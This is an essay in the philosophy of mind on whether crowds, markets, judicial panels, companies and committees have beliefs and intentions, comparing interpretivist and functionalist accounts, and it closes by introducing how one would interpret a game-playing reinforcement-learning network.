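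Pettit describes a group of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but he denies that they are a group agent. We can't tell from how the group is organised what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We can only work out what helpful individuals like these would do. A club or a company, by contrast, has procedures for pursuing its goals in new circumstances.

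An ideal interpreter might not accept this contrast. She knows what everyone on the beach is disposed to do, so she knows whether they would have launched the raft. Pettit can exclude the beach group only by considering where those dispositions come from, not just how well the group's behaviour fits an interpretation.

His distinction also makes the market a hard case. Markets adjust to new circumstances, although traders follow no shared plan for making them adjust. Pettit allows that an ant colony can be an agent without such a plan, because each ant does its part more or less mechanically. He thinks human beings can form a group agent only if they knowingly play their parts in it, because we hold each person responsible for what they do. But a trader can be fully responsible for each trade without knowing what all the trades together bring about, so responsibility alone doesn't settle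 whether the market is an agent.

### Where to set the threshold

One contradiction doesn't by itself show that a market or crowd has no attitudes, because a person can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose a woman with 20 to spend bought 4 pasta and 8 rice one week and 8 pasta and 4 rice the next, at the same prices that Ana and Ben faced. Her purchases would contradict each other as the market's do, but we would say that she had changed her mind or hadn't looked at the prices, not that she had no desires.

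We could measure how serious the contradiction is by how much money the shopper wastes. Each week she spends 20 on one basket when the other, which her choice in the other week shows she prefers, would have cost 16, so she wastes up to a fifth of her money. A threshold that allowed a quarter to be wasted would admit both her and the market, while one that allowed only a tenth would exclude both, along with many other careless shoppers.

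Lowering the threshold therefore admits some markets, but raising it doesn't exclude all of them. Suppose instead that, whatever the prices, Ana spends a fifth of her money on pasta and Ben spends three-fifths of his. Together they always spend 8 of their 20 on pasta. They buy 8 pasta and 6 rice in week 1, and 4 pasta and 12 rice in week 2. Neither total was affordable when they bought the other. No change in prices could make their totals contradictory, because the totals are what a single shopper would buy if she always spent two-fifths of her money on pasta. This market meets even a standard of perfect consistency, which most people don't meet.

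List and Pettit could answer that the market is consistent only by luck. If Ben's tastes changed to the ones in the first example, nothing would stop the totals from becoming contradictory. A person who notices a contradiction usually tries to remove it, but Roelofs says that groups which merely share attitudes and cooperate well don't generally correct their inconsistencies as a full agent would. Whether something corrects its contradictions is a better test than how many it has, since it explains why we forgive the careless shopper. But the betting market passes this test, at least for its prices, because traders profit from removing inconsistencies. List and Pettit might object that the traders do this for their own benefit, whereas the members of some groups deliberately design the group to be consistent, but then a group's structure matters as well as its rationality.

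### Describing the options

So far, the interpreter has decided which options the crowd and the market choose between. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome that shows how much depends on that decision. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly.

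Maurice's preferences form a circle, yet they make sense. The usual solution is to remove the circle by saying that he has four options instead of three. From most to least preferred, they are staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

Unfortunately, this method works for every circle of preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", then rank the first above B and the second below C. The crowd's ranking, from best to worst, is then to stay when only the front gate is open, to leave by the front gate, to leave by the side gate, and to stay when only the side gate is open.

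The market's contradiction can be removed just as easily. In both weeks, Ana and Ben together buy more of whichever food costs more, so we can say that the market prefers expensive food and desires rice more when its price is high. Some people have tastes like that, and we don't call them inconsistent.

If we can redescribe options without limit, a requirement of consistency rules nothing out. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this result against a view inspired by David Hume. The "moderate Humean" thinks that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, but that some combinations are. Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice has a reason to distinguish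 the two ways of staying there.

Filipović gives an example of someone without such a reason. Herb wants only the highest return on his money, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He says he hates the idea of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is available. Since his dislike has nothing to do with returns, Broome's rule seems to require Herb to treat Fiat as the same option whatever the alternative, and his preferences remain circular.

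The rule is harder to apply to a variation on Maurice. Suppose he wouldn't feel cowardly at home, but knows he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. Filipović objects that we can't decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes unless we already know whether it is rational to prefer one of them. He would rather not redescribe the options, and suggests that rationality may not require us to avoid circular preferences in every kind of choice. But if Maurice's circular preferences are acceptable as they stand, someone who wants to exclude crowds needs some other reason to object to the crowd's.

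A rationality threshold can therefore exclude something only if we first make assumptions about the content of its attitudes, including which options it distinguishes and which differences between them it could sensibly care about. Davidson's principle of charity includes assumptions of this kind as well as a requirement of consistency. In a passage that Brown quotes, Davidson says that an interpreter will look for a theory that finds the other person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

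The interpreter has some independent support for these assumptions in Maurice's case. Maurice can say that he is afraid of being a coward, and the same fear helps to predict what he will do when his friends suggest swimming in a freezing lake. An interpretivist could accept a finer description of someone's options only when it also helps to explain other choices. This rule requires no knowledge of anyone's brain. It excludes the finer description of the crowd's options, because a special dislike of staying when only the side gate is open explains nothing else the crowd does. It would also count against interpreting the market as snobbish if Ana and Ben bought less of other foods when those foods became more expensive.

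It does not exclude the market in which Ana and Ben spend fixed shares of their money, because the interpreter needs no special descriptions to make those purchases consistent. To deny that this market wants pasta, the interpreter has to assume that wanting pasta involves more than buying it consistently. Ana, for example, looks forward to her dinner and is disappointed when the shop has run out. To predict reactions like these, the interpreter would have to interpret Ana instead of the market.

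## A panel of three judges

The market in which Ana and Ben spend fixed shares of their money is consistent only because of their tastes. Other groups follow rules that keep their judgments consistent whatever their members think. A panel of judges shows why a group might need such rules.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. The judges disagree:

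| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the panel adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the defendant meets both conditions for liability and yet is not liable.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take the case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The contradiction arises because different judges make up the two majorities, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. In a group this small, the contradiction is fairly rare. Three judges can vote on the two conditions in 64 ways, and only six produce it, which are the votes in the table and the five other ways of assigning them to the judges.

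A group that makes many connected decisions has more chances to contradict itself, even if it makes them at different times. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. If a majority opposes those cuts, the party's policies will be inconsistent unless it is willing to borrow.

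### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

The panel could try another rule, such as requiring more than a bare majority. List and Pettit proved that this can't solve the problem in general. They consider rules that meet three conditions:

1. Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
2. Anonymity: it makes no difference which member cast which vote.
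3. Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, so if the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

The theorem is that no such rule always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if, for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, and consistent if the group never accepts both. They are deductively closed if the group accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from those it has accepted. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

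The votes in the table are enough to prove it for three judges. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of votes for a proposition matters, and that a given number has the same effect for every proposition. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" have two votes each, and "liable" has one.

- If two votes are enough, the panel accepts that there was a valid contract, that there was a breach and that the defendant is not liable, which is a contradiction.
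- If two votes are not enough, the panel rejects "not liable". To be complete, it has to accept "liable", with only one vote. It then has to accept "valid contract" as well, because this follows from "liable", but "valid contract" has two votes and two are not enough.

A similar argument works for any larger odd number of judges. If the number is even, the judges may split equally on whether the defendant is liable. "Liable" and "not liable" then have equal support, so the panel must accept both or neither.

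A group can still be consistent if it gives something up. It could give up completeness by requiring unanimity, but this panel would then have no view on any of the questions. It could instead rely on its members having similar outlooks. List and Pettit show that majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of members if we can line them up from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The group then always agrees with its middle member, who is consistent. We can't line up the three judges in this way, and a court can't choose its cases to suit its judges' opinions.

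The panel could also give up anonymity and let one judge decide everything. Its judgments would then be as consistent as that judge's, but they would not be the panel's own in any interesting sense. For this reason, Moen denies in *Redundant Group Agency* that a group run by a dictator is an agent.

### Deciding by the premises

List and Pettit's remaining option is to give up systematicity by treating some propositions as more basic than others. The judges vote only on whether there was a valid contract and whether there was a breach, and the panel accepts whatever follows. In this case, the panel accepts both conditions by two votes to one, so it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he is not. This premise-based procedure never leads to a contradiction if the premises are logically independent, meaning any combination of answers to them is possible. The group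 also needs a way to break ties.

A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks that a different one of these conditions fails, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three employees accept each condition, so the premise-based procedure commits the company to buying the guard.

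According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit claims that some groups face overwhelming pressure to put consistency first, despite this drawback. A court has to give reasons for its decisions, and a party that keeps contradicting its own announcements will lose voters' trust. Pettit and List conclude that such a group can have a mind of its own.

The example refutes only the simple account on which a group believes something if and only if most of its members do, because the panel's view still depends entirely on how the judges vote about the contract and the breach. "The panel thinks he is liable" can also mean either that most of the judges think he is liable or that the panel has officially found him liable. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, argues that ascriptions of belief to groups are highly ambiguous, and that listeners often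 can't tell from the context which meaning the speaker intends.

The judges' opinions don't determine the official finding by themselves, either. If the panel voted directly on liability, it would find the defendant not liable. To remain consistent, it would then have to deny either that there was a valid contract or that there was a breach, and, as Moen points out, the vote on liability doesn't settle which.

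### Is a consistent group a believer?

The premise-based procedure ensures that the panel meets the consistency part of List and Pettit's rationality threshold. Voting on premises can also make a group more responsive to evidence. If the ten detectives had voted separately on each of the five facts in Bill's alibi, they would have accepted all five and concluded that he was innocent.

Moen discusses a less reassuring kind of case, in which different members decide different premises. Suppose that a council's engineers decide whether a bridge is corroded, and its lawyers decide whether the bridge must close if it is corroded. The engineers think the bridge is corroded but that corrosion would not require closing it. The lawyers think corrosion would require closing it but that it is not corroded. Everyone thinks the bridge can stay open, yet the council concludes that it must close. Moen treats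 a belief that all the members reject as a sign that the group is failing to track the facts. But if the engineers are right about corrosion and the lawyers are right about the law, the bridge must close, so the council's conclusion is true even though every member rejects it.

Mere consistency is easy to achieve. Someone could connect six switches to a lamp, three for the contract and three for the breach, so that the lamp lights only if at least two switches in each set are on. This device would always follow the premise-based procedure, but it wouldn't believe that anybody was liable.

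Unlike the device, the panel examines evidence before voting and reuses its findings afterwards. Having found that the contract was valid, it may rely on that finding when it sets damages, decides who pays the legal costs or hears another claim under the same contract. Block's look-up table lacked this shared use of information. The panel's written record can therefore meet a modest internal-representation constraint, although a panel that meets once, answers two questions and disbands barely does so.

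### Ford, the Navy and the written judgment

In *Organizations as true believers*, Tollefsen (2002) argues that some organisations pass the interpretivist's test. When petrol prices rise, we can predict that the Ford Motor Company will discount its large vehicles, because it wants to avoid losses and believes fewer people will buy them while fuel is expensive. We can also explain why the Navy fires on some ships during a blockade. Under its published rules of engagement, it fires in certain conditions on anyone it believes to have hostile intent. If having beliefs is just being interpretable in this way, Ford and the Navy have beliefs.

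In her later book, Tollefsen describes interpreting groups as "just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals". Reviewing the book in *Groups as Agents*, Ritchie notes that it assumes interpretivism without arguing for it. The book therefore gives readers who already reject interpretivism little reason to ascribe beliefs to Ford. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* treats the success of such ascriptions as some evidence that they are true, but grants that false theories can also be useful.

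Tollefsen does require more than successful prediction. Her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations*, holds that a believer must have a "rational point of view" from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. The panel seems to have one. Judge 2 can reason that the panel, having found a valid contract and a breach, should find the defendant liable. This conclusion is correct even though Judge 2 thinks there was no breach.

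The panel can also meet her requirement of interpretable speech by publishing a judgment that sets out its findings and reasons. This also reduces indeterminacy. If a panel dismisses a claim without comment, we can't tell whether it thinks there was no contract or no breach. We can learn which from a written judgment, and check that judgment against what the panel does in later cases.

Speech can mislead, though. Brown discusses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking is harmful. For financial reasons, they agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is safe. An interpreter who considered only the company's announcements would say that it believes this. If the company also set money aside for lawsuits by sick smokers, an interpreter who considered everything it did would have good reason to think it was lying.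 The speech requirement therefore works best as an addition to the test of prediction.

### The car and its driver

A sceptic about group belief can accept interpretivism and still object that we are not really interpreting the group. When you drive behind another car, you can predict that it will stop at a red light and slow down in heavy traffic. You are interpreting the driver, so you don't conclude that the car has beliefs. Similarly, the sceptic says, senior officers control what the Navy does and executives set Ford's prices, so our predictions succeed because of what those people believe and want.

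Interpretivists can't simply dismiss this objection, because they gave the same kind of answer about Peacocke's marionette, whose movements depended on a computer on Mars. But the principle behind that answer needs a restriction, because a woman's neurons control what she does and we don't conclude that they have her beliefs. The controller must itself be something we can interpret as having the relevant attitudes.

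The objection is then strong against a company whose owner makes every decision, but weaker against the panel. Judge 1 agrees with the verdict but could not have imposed it alone. In the case of the electrocution guard, none of the employees agrees with the decision. The three judges together control the panel, but when they follow its procedure they are the panel at work, and are not separate from it as a driver is from a car.

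The sceptic can answer that the judges have other attitudes that explain the verdict. Suppose no naval officer personally thinks the Navy should fire on a ship, but the rules of engagement require it. The officers fire because they are committed to following the rules. In the same way, Judges 2 and 3 sign the judgment because they believe the panel should follow its procedure.

This explains why they sign, but they believe only that the panel should find the defendant liable, not that he is liable. The sceptic must therefore say that the verdict expresses a position the panel has adopted for the purposes of the case, not a belief. Philosophers call this kind of attitude acceptance. For example, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, without believing it.

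Interpretivists can reply that we tell the barrister's acceptance from belief partly by how she behaves outside court, where she might refuse to lend her client money. The panel does nothing outside its official business that could reveal a different opinion. But this lack of other behaviour also makes it hard to show that the panel believes its verdict, so it helps the sceptic as much as the interpretivist. An organisation such as Ford is a clearer case because it builds factories and borrows money as well as setting prices, so more of its behaviour can show what it takes to be true.

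### What the group's attitudes add

Another objection starts from Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, which was that ascribing attitudes to it gave us no new predictions. To predict what Ford will do, we seem to need assumptions about what its executives believe and want. Once we have made them, we can already predict the discounts, so ascribing a further belief to Ford gives us no new predictions.

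Tollefsen suggests we can often ignore the individual managers. *Two theories of group agency* (Strohmaier 2019) cites her example of predicting how Ford will respond to higher petrol prices without considering what particular managers do. A sceptic will say we are still assuming somebody at Ford wants profits and can read a sales report, but we may make that assumption only because of what we know about the company. If Ford appoints a new pricing manager we know nothing about, we can expect her to discount large vehicles because Ford needs to sell them.

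A group can have attitudes even when we learn about it from its members. *Explaining Collective Agency* defends a version of interpretivism on which the members' attitudes are our main evidence for the group's. On this view, we can find out what Ford thinks by finding out what its executives think.

The sceptic's test is also too strict if it requires the group's attitudes to add something to everything we could know about its members. Nozick's Martians could predict stockbrokers by physics alone, and Dennett's best reply was that they would miss a pattern. The panel's behaviour has a similar kind of pattern. Of the 64 ways in which the judges can vote on the two conditions, 16 lead to a finding of liability, and in all 16 the panel will go on to consider damages. An observer who knows that the panel has found the defendant liable can predict this without knowing how anyone voted. In six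 of the 16 cases, most of the judges think the defendant is not liable, so an observer who knew only their opinions on liability would probably make the wrong prediction.

The Martians' physics, however, is enormously more complicated than talk of beliefs and desires, whereas a description of the three judges' votes and their procedure is hardly longer than a description of the panel's attitudes. The description of votes and procedure also explains more, including why two judges seem unhappy with the verdict. So although the pattern in the panel's behaviour is real, ascribing attitudes to the panel saves us very little work.

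Group attitudes add more to our predictions when an organisation is large or outlasts its members. Suppose that a court decided ten years ago that a certain kind of contract was valid, and all its judges have since retired. A lawyer who has read the old judgment can predict how the court will treat the next such contract, even if she knows nothing about the new judges and they have not yet read the judgment. Brown argues that anyone who rejects the majority account of group belief should also allow that a group can have evidence that none of its members has. The old judgment is a plausible example. The sceptic can reply that the prediction still depends on the new judges' willingness to follow precedent. But that willingness is the same for every earlier decision, so the lawyer also needs to know what the court has already held to predict how it will treat this contract.

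Predictions of this kind are less reliable when members vote strategically. Moen describes a party whose members all believe that emissions cause global warming, but most vote to deny it so that the party doesn't have to support cutting emissions. An interpreter who expects the party to believe what the evidence supports will be wrong about what it does, and will have to consider the members' motives to understand why.

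## Two committees with the same members

An interpreter can study a court or a company by watching what it does. This is harder when two groups have the same members, because whatever one does, the other seems to do as well. Strohmaier uses such a pair to argue that interpretivism about groups is false, and that functionalism does better because it can take a group's inner states into account.

His groups are committees in a philosophy department. The department puts everyone's name in an urn, draws five names for one committee, puts them back and draws five for the next. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same members. (In a department of ten, the chance of this for any two committees is 1 in 252.) Strohmaier stipulates that the committees consist only of their members, so that no files or equipment are parts of them. His argument then begins as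 follows:

1. If interpretivism is true, a group's attitudes depend only on its outward behaviour and its dispositions to behave.
2. A group's outward behaviour is whatever its members do that engages with something outside the group.
3. So two committees with the same members share all their outward behaviour.
4. So if one committee intends something that the other doesn't, an interpretivist has to explain how they can differ.

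If the members email a text about teaching methods and sign it "the teaching committee", the signature shows which committee intended to send it. But suppose they invite the whole department to the pub in an unsigned email from a shared account. Only the public engagement committee decided to do this, but nothing in the email shows that.

The interpretivist can appeal to dispositions. If the head of department asked who was responsible, the members would name the public engagement committee. Strohmaier accepts this appeal to dispositions. Both committees have the disposition, since they have the same five members, but the members would name only one committee. Interpretivists can therefore ascribe different attitudes to groups that behave alike, as long as something the members do or would do identifies the right group.

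### A decision that leaves no trace

Strohmaier's final version removes these dispositions. Under an obscure university rule, each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin toss will settle what each committee intends:

| Coin | The teaching committee intends to dissolve | The public engagement committee intends to dissolve |
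|---|---|---|
| Heads | Itself | Itself |
| Tails | The public engagement committee | The teaching committee |

The coin lands heads, and both committees immediately cease to exist, as they would have if it had landed tails. Asking them beforehand wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew how the coin would land, and they can't be asked afterwards because they no longer exist.

The coin causes a difficulty. It isn't a member of either committee, so by Strohmaier's definition tossing it is outward behaviour, and an ideal interpreter would see it land heads. She would also know what the members would have said if asked, just before the toss, what heads would mean. From these two facts she could work out the answer. To fix this, Strohmaier suggests in a footnote that the randomness occur in the members' own decisions. We can suppose that one member chooses between the two plans on a whim and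 announces her choice to the other four.

An interpretivist could still say that the committees would have told us what they intended if they had lasted a moment longer. Strohmaier rules out dispositions that can never show themselves, since he thinks an interpreter could discover them only by examining the group's inner workings. He cites Mölder's view that the relevant patterns must be apt to appear to interpreters. But only a university rule prevents the committees from answering. If a stray bullet killed a man at the instant he made a decision, we could still ask what he would have told us had it missed. We can likewise ask what the committees would have said if the university had suspended its rule for a minute. Strohmaier's example therefore seems to count more against Mölder's interpretivism than against a version like Lewis's, which doesn't depend on what anyone could discover.

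### One group, or no intentions

Strohmaier considers four other replies that interpretivists could give. One is that there was only ever one group, which intended to end both committees. He answers that most philosophers who work on groups now think two groups can have the same members. The teaching committee has duties that the public engagement committee lacks, and one thing can't both have and lack the same duties.

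Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, describes opponents of this view, called "pluralists", who hold that a group is in some sense just its members. A pluralist could say that the same five people had two jobs, as one person might be both captain and treasurer of a club. But a group can change its members. If someone had resigned from the teaching committee alone, it would have had four members and the other committee five. A pluralist has to explain how the committees could have had different members if each was simply those five people.

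Interpretivists could instead deny that the committees intended anything. Strohmaier replies that the committees meet every condition that interpretivists have placed on group agents. They behave rationally, they have made interpretable statements in the past, and they are much more ordinary than a body controlled from Mars. An interpretivist might deny only this intention, because it takes effect as soon as the committee forms it and so can't guide any later action. We could describe the event as an act like resigning, which someone can do just by saying "I resign", but we would still have to say which committee dissolved which.

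### Is there a fact about who dissolved whom?

A third reply is that there are two committees but no fact about which of them intended to dissolve which. But the difference between each committee dissolving itself and each dissolving the other seems too large to dismiss. If two people die, it matters a great deal whether each shot himself or they shot each other. Strohmaier objects that the members know what happened, since they were in the room, and they would all say that each committee had dissolved itself.

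This doesn't refute the reply by itself. The members know what one of them announced, but an interpretivist can agree that she announced it and still deny that her words gave the committees different intentions. Similarly, a barber may know exactly how many hairs a customer has left even though there is no fact about whether the customer is bald.

But the customer is a borderline case, whereas the announcement was explicit. If the same words had appeared in an email to the department, interpretivists would agree that they settled the matter. If a cleaner had been in the room and the member had addressed her announcement to him too, the announcement would have been outward behaviour, and the committees would have had definite intentions. On the indeterminacy reply, then, whether there is a fact about what the committees intended depends on whether the cleaner is there, even though the members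 make the same decision in the same words either way. This is much harder to accept than indeterminacy about the man who had never made up his mind whether to trust weather forecasts.

A more cautious interpretivist could say that the members know what each committee officially decided, but there is no fact about whether either committee had an intention of the kind a person has. This avoids the problem with the cleaner, whose presence makes no difference to the official decision. It also casts doubt on many other group intentions, since an explicit decision that every member understands is about the best evidence we ever have of a committee's intentions.

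### Where a committee's inside begins

The cleaner matters only because of where Strohmaier draws the line between a group's outward behaviour and its inner workings. The interpretivist's remaining reply is that he draws it in the wrong place, and that what the members say to one another is part of the committee's behaviour. Strohmaier answers that interpretivism about individuals is a substantial theory because it leaves out what happens inside the skull. If interpretivists about groups could use the members' private discussions, he argues, their theory would hardly differ from functionalism.

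A group has no skull to separate its internal processes from its outward behaviour, so Strohmaier needs another boundary. He counts what the members do as outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. For a library team, this includes putting books on shelves but not discussing where to put them. He doesn't treat everything the members do as internal, because the team would then have no behaviour at all.

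This line gives strange results. A vote by show of hands is internal, but a vote on paper seems to be outward behaviour, since the ballot papers aren't members of the committee. Strohmaier says that slight effects, such as moving the air by speaking, don't count as engaging with something external, and he leaves it to interpretivists to make the criterion more precise. He adds that if nobody could find a principled line, functionalism would win. But without such a line, we would only lose a way of telling the two theories apart for groups, which doesn't favour either theory.

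The comparison with the skull also supports a different boundary, one that lets us count a committee's discussions as behaviour without counting brain activity. A man alone in his kitchen who mutters "I'll sell the car" isn't addressing anyone, but his muttering is still behaviour that an interpreter can use. A committee's discussion is more like muttering than the firing of neurons, because it consists of sentences that an interpreter can understand by her usual methods. People who want to know what a committee intends already read its minutes or ask someone who was at the meeting.

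Interpretivism would still differ from functionalism on this wider view of behaviour. Suppose a company settles every lawsuit before trial, although nobody there has proposed or written down such a policy. An interpretivist can say that the company wants to stay out of court, because this desire best explains its behaviour. A functionalist has to find a state of the company that plays the role of the desire, and may find only separate decisions by different lawyers.

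### Votes, minutes and memories

Several things in a group could serve as its inner representations. A vote has content when combined with the question being voted on, but a show of hands lasts only seconds. Members may also vote strategically, as in Moen's example of the party, although the result can still represent the group's official view. Minutes last longer and can guide people who weren't at the meeting.

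Under Strohmaier's stipulation, however, a minute book is not part of the committee. If we counted each committee's minute book as part of it, the committees would no longer share all their parts, and we could open the books to see what each had decided. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, distinguishes groups, which consist only of people, from "hybrids" such as ships and laboratories, which include equipment. He thinks corporations are hybrids too. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, likewise argue that theories of collective agency have neglected the role of non-human things.

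Epstein discusses an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in which Otto, who has a poor memory, relies on a notebook as other people rely on their memories. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook's contents can be among his beliefs. Epstein doubts that a similar argument would make a notebook part of a group's beliefs. He thinks the example better supports the view that a group and its notebook together form a larger system that has beliefs.

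Members' memories don't raise this problem, and they can combine. In another of Epstein's examples, George remembers "the categorical something-or-other" and Martha remembers "the something-or-other imperative". Together they may have a thought about the categorical imperative that neither has alone. Epstein admits that such cases need more work, but this one suggests how a group could represent something that none of its members represents.

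A sceptic can accept that all these records and memories exist and still deny that the group represents anything. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert makes much the same objection as the sceptic about Ford, but he asks what a group's attitudes explain rather than what they help us predict. If Microsoft hires Sally to work on a new operating system, the thoughts of the people who handled her application and the documents they passed around completely explain why she now has a key to an office, so an intention of Microsoft's own would add nothing to the explanation.

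One objection is that, by the same reasoning, people would have no thoughts, since neurons completely explain their movements. Rupert replies that psychology describes patterns that we can't state naturally in terms of neurons, so we have a reason to accept thoughts as a new kind of thing. A group's intentions would only be more things of a kind we already accept, and we shouldn't accept more of them than we need.

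His best example concerns birds called great tits. If 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, a flock divides between them in roughly those proportions. The flock seems to have solved a problem, but the split arises simply because each bird visits each site in proportion to the food it has found there.

Committees are a harder case for Rupert, because their members act partly on what the committee has decided. He can reply that the members respond only to a document or to their own memories of the meeting. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* gives a reason not to count the document as the group's own representation. It holds that group cognition requires states with original intentionality, whose content doesn't come from how other minds use them. The ink in a minute book means something only because people read it as English. But Dennett rejects the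 distinction between original and derived intentionality even for people, so an interpretivist who follows him has no reason to use it against groups.

### Whose representation is it?

Strohmaier thinks a functionalist can tell the committees apart by requiring a causal link between an intention and the agent's representation of itself. The members think of some decisions as made by "us, the teaching committee" and of others as made by "us, the public engagement committee". An intention belongs to the committee whose self-representation it is linked to. He offers this as one possible solution and admits that it needs independent support, since otherwise a functionalist would be adopting it only to handle this example.

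The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He already knew that someone was making a mess, but he stopped to fix his own bag only when he thought of that person as himself. To act on an intention, an agent apparently needs some way of representing the action as one that it is itself to perform. This is a good independent reason to connect intentions with self-representation, though it applies less clearly to beliefs about the weather.

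It is harder to say what makes a representation of the teaching committee that committee's representation of *itself*. The representation is in the heads of five people who also make up the public engagement committee. If the committees share all their outward behaviour because they share their members, they seem to share everything in their members' heads too. The same thought could then be the teaching committee's representation of itself or the public engagement committee's representation of another committee. We can't decide between these without already knowing which committee the thought belongs to, which is what the link was supposed to determine.

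A functionalist could appeal to the thought's effects. Decisions that the members label "teaching committee" affect later decisions about courses and exams, while decisions with the other label affect open days. This would distinguish the committees for most of the time they exist, but an interpreter could observe the same effects. In the final example, the committees dissolve before the new intentions can have any such effects.

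A better answer appeals to the university's rules. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Peter French's view that a collective's internal decision structure lets us redescribe events as things the collective intends. The rules of each committee might specify who can make decisions for it and how, so that the member's announcement counts as two decisions, one for each committee. This fits Epstein's view that members' attitudes don't fully determine the attitudes of most groups. But interpretivists can use the rules too, because an ideal interpreter knows the group's surroundings. Functionalists have an advantage only if the interpreter isn't allowed to hear the announcement, and the example of the man muttering in his kitchen suggests that she should be allowed to hear it.

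Some functionalists might not ascribe intentions to these committees at all. In *Macrocognition* (2014), Bryce Huebner sets out principles for when we should avoid ascribing mental states to groups. According to one, we should be wary when the members already have capacities of the same kind as the one we want to ascribe to the group. Each of Strohmaier's five philosophers can intend to dissolve a committee. If this principle rules out ascribing intentions to the committees, there is no difference between the committees' intentions for either theory to explain.

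### Believing and merely accepting

Even when we know which group has an attitude, we may not know whether it is a belief. The philosopher Marvin Backes argues that we can't tell from behaviour whether someone believes something or only accepts it for practical purposes, as the barrister accepts her client's innocence. A man who turns left to get to the bank may believe that the bank is on the left or merely accept that it is. Similarly, Ford would discount its large vehicles whether it believed or only accepted that high petrol prices would reduce demand for them.

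Backes doesn't conclude that interpretivism is false. He suggests that interpretivists could say that anything whose behaviour we can reliably interpret either believes things or accepts them. But then our success in interpreting Ford doesn't show that it believes anything. Tollefsen has suggested that accepting something involves believing it to some degree. If so, our success would show that Ford believes things at least to some degree. Backes objects that people often accept a claim for the sake of argument without believing it at all.

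Backes also says that the usual ways of distinguishing belief from acceptance don't concern observable behaviour. Some philosophers say that a belief comes with a feeling that it is true. Others say that beliefs respond to evidence and not to our goals, or that we can't adopt them at will. He is right about the feeling, but the other two differences should affect what people and groups do. If a company abandons a sales forecast when it becomes inconvenient, without any new evidence, the company probably never believed it. If the company keeps the forecast when dropping it would be more profitable, but drops it when sales figures contradict it, the company looks much more like a believer. A single turn at a corner can't show this, but an ideal interpreter also knows what the man or the company would do in other circumstances.

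Changing the stakes can help too. Suppose a construction firm plans for a bridge to open in June, orders the signs and books a band for the ceremony. The client then offers a £1 million bonus if the bridge opens in June, in return for a £9 million penalty if it doesn't. On average, the firm would gain from this offer only if the chance of a June opening were above 90 per cent. The firm declines and tells its bank to expect the first toll income in September. The most natural interpretation is that the firm accepts the June date for scheduling but believes the bridge will open later.

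The refusal alone would have been weak evidence, for the same reason that the umbrella carrier's choices were. The firm might have been 95 per cent sure of June but unable to survive a £9 million loss. An interpreter could check whether the firm would also refuse a bonus of £1,000 against a penalty of £9,000, which it could easily afford. What the firm tells the bank is useful because, in that different context, it has no reason to keep its builders to a tight schedule.

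This example also counts against the philosopher K. Brad Wray's view that what we call group beliefs are really acceptances. Wray's reason is that groups adopt their views to further their goals. The firm did adopt the June date to further its goals, but its September estimate seems to follow the evidence. Margaret Gilbert, in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), likewise notes that something else in groups deserves the name "collective acceptance" better than collective belief does.

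A committee that meets once and disbands, like the panel of judges, may do too little to show whether it believed its assumptions. The best evidence would then be what the members said to one another. If they agreed to use a figure "for planning purposes", they accepted it, whatever they thought of it privately. Under Strohmaier's boundary, an interpreter could use that remark only if an outsider heard it.

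## A game-playing network: coin or right-hand wall

Unlike a committee, a neural network that plays a video game can't say what it has decided, so an interpreter has to infer what it wants from its moves. Such a network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network earns more reward.

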